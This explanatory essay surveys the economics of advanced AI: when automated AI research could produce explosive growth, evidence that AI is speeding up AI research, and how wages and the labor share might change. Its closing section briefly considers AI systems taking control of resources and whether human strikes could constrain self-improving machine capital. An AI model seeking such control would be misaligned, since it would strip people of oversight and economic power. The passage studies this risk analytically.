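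Research may also need information that only real economic activity supplies. Trammell and Korinek suggest that AI advanced quickly in recent years because developers found ways to use the vast amount of data on the internet, and that further advances may require data on what people learn at work. Without that data, even a huge number of AI researchers as capable as Einstein would eventually make little progress. This would prevent an explosion driven by software alone, but research and output could still grow explosively together, because a larger economy generates more data. In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), AI researchers discussed computing power as a possible limit in 11 interviews and data in 5.

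### Feedback between software and hardware

Technology has been a single quantity in the models so far. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), which Korinek wrote with three others, divides research into sectors that raise one another's productivity.

Two sectors can produce explosive growth together even if neither would alone. In a simplified case, virtual researchers work on both software and chips, and more efficient software or better chips let a lab run more of them. If λ/β is 0.6 in each sector, a 1% increase in research effort eventually improves software by 0.6% and chips by 0.6%. The number of virtual researchers then rises by about 1.2%, more than the original increase. The full model also includes the loop in which higher output funds more research.

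In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues find that complete automation of software research, together with 5% automation in other sectors, produces a singularity within six years. The six years are counted from when AI does all software research, not from today. The result holds despite bottlenecks if tasks are automated fast enough.

The estimated chance of sustained acceleration is higher for loops that include more of the physical economy. *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, from the research organization Forethought, gives about a 50% chance that better software alone would sustain accelerating progress, 65% for better chip technology alone, and 80% for producing more chips.

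Reaching full automation is a separate problem. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes AI's research output per unit of computing power from the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. An explosion requires strong enough returns in both. If AI only becomes more efficient at the tasks it can already do, the people doing the remaining tasks limit progress, just as in the task model of production. The software estimate in the table measures only efficiency, so even a ratio well above 1 does not establish that an explosion would occur. Benjamin Jones (2025) applies similar reasoning to research in general, from cancer treatments to software design. In that model, AI's effect depends on its share of the tasks, its productivity at them, and the strength of the bottlenecks.

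### Evidence from AI research

AI already seems to be speeding up AI research. Staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026, studying internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. They guess that AI causes about 80% of the acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, and found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

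The estimate depends on how METR measures progress. An index of benchmark scores gives a 1.9-times speed-up for Anthropic's models, but only a 1.4-times speed-up when METR includes models from all developers. Outsiders also cannot check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers.

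AI does less well when it has to come up with the ideas. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI in which models tried to invent a training technique as good as a recent human one they had never seen. The human technique lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's performance gain, after experiments that used thousands of dollars of computing time. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* draws a similar conclusion from two case studies, in which agents spent six days on the central questions of unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the papers' authors rejected both results.

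These findings are compatible because AI can double the speed of research by writing code and running experiments while people still choose most of the questions. In the survey's terms, ξ is positive but still below λ.

Research speed could double without the singularity condition holding, because a large, one-time increase in research effort would speed up progress for a while even with λ well below β. An explosion would show up as a growth rate that kept rising as the models improved, after allowing for any extra staff and computing power.

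### Why there might be little warning

In the revision, Trammell and Korinek argue that if AI automates research first, ordinary economic data may show little beforehand. AI research is a small part of the economy, and faster progress inside a lab does not raise GDP until firms use the results. Epoch AI and the AI Futures Project have each modeled the feedback quantitatively, and their models suggest that AI could automate almost all research within several years and that rapid economic growth would follow. Trammell and Korinek call some elements of both models speculative.

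Hyperbolic growth also looks unremarkable for most of its course. In the 100-year example above, growth starts at 2% a year and rises to 4% after 50 years, 8% after 75 and 20% after 90. Nordhaus's tests could therefore stay negative until shortly before growth becomes explosive.

Weak growth figures are therefore poor evidence against a research-led explosion, but this also makes the hypothesis hard to test with them. Data on research itself are more useful. Trammell and Korinek cite a 2024 paper by Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, who found that capital's share of the inputs to AI research was growing substantially and at an accelerating pace. That share is closely related to ξ, although it also includes the computers that human researchers use for their own experiments.

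## What happens to the labor share and to wages

Trammell and Korinek expect the labor share to approach zero once machines can replace workers throughout production. In the revision, they are much less certain about wages, which could rise or fall even if the labor share approaches zero.

### Wages can rise while the labor share falls

In the CES production function, the labor share is (BL/Y)^ρ. Multiplying it by output per worker gives the wage:

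w = B^ρ L^(ρ−1) Y^(1−ρ)

If B and L are constant, the labor share is proportional to Y^(−ρ) and the wage is proportional to Y^(1−ρ). The table shows what happens when output rises a hundredfold and the labor share starts at 60%.

| ρ | Elasticity of substitution | Wage is multiplied by | Final labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 63 | 38% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 10 | 6% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.6 | 1% |
| 1 | infinite | 1 | 0.6% |

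These figures start from an economy where machines are already gross substitutes for workers. They leave out any jump in wages during the switch.

Wages rise in the first three rows because extra machines drive down the return on existing ones. With constant returns to scale, whatever the owners of existing machines lose goes to workers. If machines are perfect substitutes for people, the return on machines doesn't fall, and workers gain nothing. The wage then equals B, so it stagnates unless labor-augmenting technology improves.

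In the revision, Trammell and Korinek compare humanoid robots to immigrants. If immigrants have the same mix of skills as the existing population, wages return to their original level once the economy has built enough equipment for the larger workforce. If immigrants have different skills, both groups gain from specializing. Wages may fall in the jobs that immigrants do best, but existing workers' total wages rise.

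Wages can fall if robots keep improving and draw investment away from the equipment that people use, or if an economy full of robots runs short of land.

### How wages can fall

Trammell and Korinek show the first effect with a model in which capital can work in a robot-only sector, where each unit produces A, or serve as equipment for workers. If z is the fraction used as equipment, output is

Y = A(1 − z)K + (zK)^α(BL)^(1−α).

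Owners move capital between robots and equipment until it earns the same return in both. When robots improve, owners shift capital out of equipment, leaving less equipment for each worker. With α at one-third, doubling A reduces equipment per worker by 65% and the wage by 29%, even though total output rises. Trammell and Korinek call this kind of progress labor-depleting.

Once both sectors are operating, wages rise only if B grows faster than α/(1 − α) times the growth rate of A. With α at one-third, that factor is one-half, so if robots improve by 10% a year, B has to grow by more than 5% a year for wages to rise. If B grew at its historical rate of about 2%, wages would fall by 3% a year.

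The revision's model in which robots become worth building has a similar condition. Once firms start building them, wages fall if the number of workers a robot can replace grows more than 1/α times as fast as general technology (three times if α is one-third).

Land can also lower wages. Suppose it receives a constant share of income, and let α now be the exponent on capital and labor combined, which is 0.95 if land receives 5%. If all technical progress is capital-augmenting, the wage is proportional to Y^(1−ρ/α), so it rises with output only if α is greater than ρ. With ρ = 0.5, a hundredfold increase in output raises wages about ninefold, instead of tenfold without land. If capital and labor are perfect substitutes (ρ = 1), the same increase lowers wages by about 21%. With a 5% land share, wages therefore fall only if machines are almost perfect substitutes for people, with an elasticity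 of substitution above 20 (ρ > 0.95).

The long version of the survey includes cases that are worse for workers. In one, by Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, land is a gross complement to everything else. As capital accumulates, landowners eventually receive almost all income, and wages fall to zero. In a model based on Hanson's, where land's share is constant, wages also fall to zero if technology improves both robots and equipment, but stagnate if it improves only equipment.

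### When labor keeps a share of income

The labor share does not have to fall to zero if making robots still requires human work. In Mookherjee and Ray's model, as described in the survey's long version, the labor share approaches 100% if robots cannot reproduce themselves, but wages level off along with output. If robots can reproduce themselves, the labor share falls to zero and the wage settles at a lower level.

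In the revision's model of self-reproducing machines, the economy can grow while the labor share stays stable if the production of consumer goods is Cobb-Douglas. Labor then receives a constant fraction, 1 − α, of spending on those goods, and wages grow with consumption. Trammell and Korinek note that this resembles recent decades, when manufacturing has relied more on capital while demand for labor in consumer services has stayed high. They still set the case aside because it requires an elasticity of substitution of exactly one, and the labor share vanishes if the elasticity is any higher.

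People may also keep paying for human work that machines could do. Korinek has suggested childcare, sports, the arts, religious services and the oversight of AI as examples. Engines replaced horses and sailboats in most of their former uses, yet total spending on them has not approached zero. Trammell and Korinek conclude that economic theory cannot predict what such old-fashioned services will be worth.

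Governments could try to steer invention toward tools that help workers. Trammell and Korinek expect that doing this permanently would be very inefficient, and so very difficult, because the higher wages rise, the more a firm gains by replacing a worker.

### Wages during the transition

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, simulate how wages change during that transition. They rank tasks by the computing power a machine needs to do them, and assume that machines become able to do ever more demanding tasks. The tasks are gross complements, with ρ = −1. At the start, machines can do 61% of tasks and labor receives 66% of income.

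| Scenario | Speed of automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Rise roughly in line with output, at about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks at once, the rest slowly | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

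If automation outpaces investment, people and machines end up working on the same tasks, and wages can collapse before machines can do everything. A worker then earns only as much as a unit of capital. The simulated economy starts with 4.6 units of capital per worker, and if capital stayed at that level, this would happen once machines could do more than about 82% of all tasks. With Korinek and Suh's parameters, the wage would fall by nearly two-thirds, from about 1.4 to 0.5. In the last scenario, investment eventually catches up and labor becomes scarce again.

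Two extensions change the outlook for wages. If a fixed resource such as minerals receives 10% of income, wages peak after about 10 years even with business as usual. If society reserves enough jobs for people, such as priest and judge, wages can keep growing after full automation becomes possible.

In the revised survey, Trammell and Korinek accept that wages would rise at first, because automation currently acts like labor-augmenting technology. They doubt that anyone can calculate the final wage from today's data, because those data measure how much labor contributes while it complements machines, not how many machines a worker would be worth if both did the same job.

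Trammell and Korinek replace (BL)^ρ in the production function with a₁(a₂BL)^ρ and choose a₁ and a₂ so that they cancel out today. With ρ = −1, they cancel whenever a₁ = a₂. But after full automation the wage is a₁a₂B instead of B. If both constants equal 2, the final wage is four times as high, and Korinek and Suh's two-thirds fall becomes a rise of about 40%. The simulations therefore show how wages could collapse, but they are weak evidence that wages would end up below today's level.

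Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, agrees that the labor share would approach zero, but does not expect machines to replace people in every job. He divides work into "bottleneck" work, which is essential for growth, and "supplementary" work, which is not. As computing power expands, the economy automates all the bottleneck work, but some supplementary work may be left to people. Wages converge to the value of the computing power needed to do the same work. For example, if replacing a worker for an hour took computing power that could otherwise produce $30 of output, the hourly wage would approach $30.

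Fortune (2026) quotes Restrepo as saying that much of today's work may never be automated, because computing power may have more important uses, such as reducing existential risks. Many human jobs could therefore remain even with a labor share near zero. In this model, their wages would depend on how much computing power it took to replace each worker and how valuable that computing power was elsewhere.

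### The next few years

The 2026 to 2030 scenarios by Korinek and colleagues cover a period too short for the capital stock to adjust fully. The scenarios divide workers into those in cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office work), which AI affects directly, and everyone else. The table gives the results for 2030, with incomes and wages relative to an economy without AI.

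| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Total labor income | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
| Total capital income | +3.1% | +18.9% | +81.4% |
| Wage in cognitive occupations | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wage in other occupations | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |

In the extreme scenario, AI performs 30% of all tasks by 2030 and output is 32% higher than without AI. Labor receives 45% of that output, so total labor income is almost the same as it would have been without AI, and nearly all of the gain goes to owners of capital. However, total wages in cognitive occupations fall by 31%, and almost 18% of cognitive workers are unemployed.

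As in Korinek and Suh's simulations, wages depend on how quickly investment responds. The scenarios assume that the supply of capital rises 3% when its rental price rises 1%. The average wage in the extreme scenario is then about 10% higher than without AI. If supply rises only 1%, the average wage is 9% lower. If investors supply any amount of capital at the usual return, the wage is 30% higher.

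Korinek and colleagues don't assign probabilities to the scenarios. They say that AI has had relatively muted effects on the labor market so far, and that the evidence on starting wages in exposed occupations is mixed. This could mean that the effects will remain small or that a larger change has only begun.

The labor share alone is not enough to determine which is right. In the United States it fell by slightly more than four percentage points in the four decades after 1980, before large language models were widely used, so a further decline would not show that AI was responsible. A decline mainly in the industries and occupations where firms were using AI to replace workers would be stronger evidence.

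### Ownership and redistribution

If labor's share approaches zero, people's incomes depend mainly on what they own or receive from others. The long version quotes the economist Richard Freeman's warning that workers without ownership stakes will become "serfs working on behalf of robots' overlords". The economist Thomas Piketty warned in 2014 that capital would become increasingly concentrated in the twenty-first century. He and Gabriel Zucman argued that capital and labor were already gross substitutes, so that accumulating capital would raise its owners' share of income. In the revision, Trammell and Korinek reject that claim about the present, citing direct estimates of the elasticity of substitution and the fact that growth is not accelerating. But they think AI may eventually vindicate Piketty's concern.

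After enough growth, even a small transfer could support everyone. Suppose output per worker is 100, of which 60 goes to wages and 40 to capital. If output rises a hundredfold while wages stay at 60, capital income reaches 9,940 per worker. A 1% tax on it, divided equally among workers, would pay each about 99, well above their wage. This calculation ignores any effect of the tax on saving.

Compensation would be a heavier burden during the transition. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in the extreme scenario, it would take a transfer of about 9% of GDP to keep cognitive workers' total income at what it would have been without AI. That is roughly the size of Social Security and Medicare combined. Everyone else would still be more than 20% better off. In a variant where AI replaces many workers but raises productivity less, and investment responds slowly, the transfer would take 84% of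 the gain in GDP. Korinek and colleagues note that transfers as large as those in the extreme scenario have never been made in response to technological change. The options they mention include retraining, income support, universal basic income and universal basic capital.

The long version of the survey barely covers such differences between workers, because it treats everyone as having the same abilities and wage. Trammell and Korinek justify this partly by supposing that AI will eventually outperform everyone, though they accept that the most skilled people might keep a substantial share of income. In one of Korinek and Suh's extensions, a shrinking group of "superstar" workers earns rising wages while automation devalues most other people's labor.

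The revision briefly discusses inequality. Scarce skills can play the same role as land, so workers who cannot acquire them may be worse off even if total wages rise. Studies so far have found that AI narrows the gap between stronger and weaker performers in coding, customer service and writing, but widens it in debating and among entrepreneurs in developing countries.

### Bargaining power over AI

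In the long version of the survey, Trammell and Korinek also connect the labor share to the risk that AI systems take control of resources. If human work remains a bottleneck, people could in principle impoverish any "robot overlords" by going on strike. They worry more about a scenario in which capital can grow, do research and improve itself without human input.

A positive labor share does not guarantee this protection. In the Cobb-Douglas case above, workers keep a constant share of spending on consumer goods, but machines can build more machines without them. A strike would stop the production of consumer goods, but the machine stock would keep growing. In Restrepo's model, people may keep many jobs, but growth does not depend on those jobs. People have the bargaining power that Trammell and Korinek describe only if they do work that the AI systems depend on and can withhold it together.
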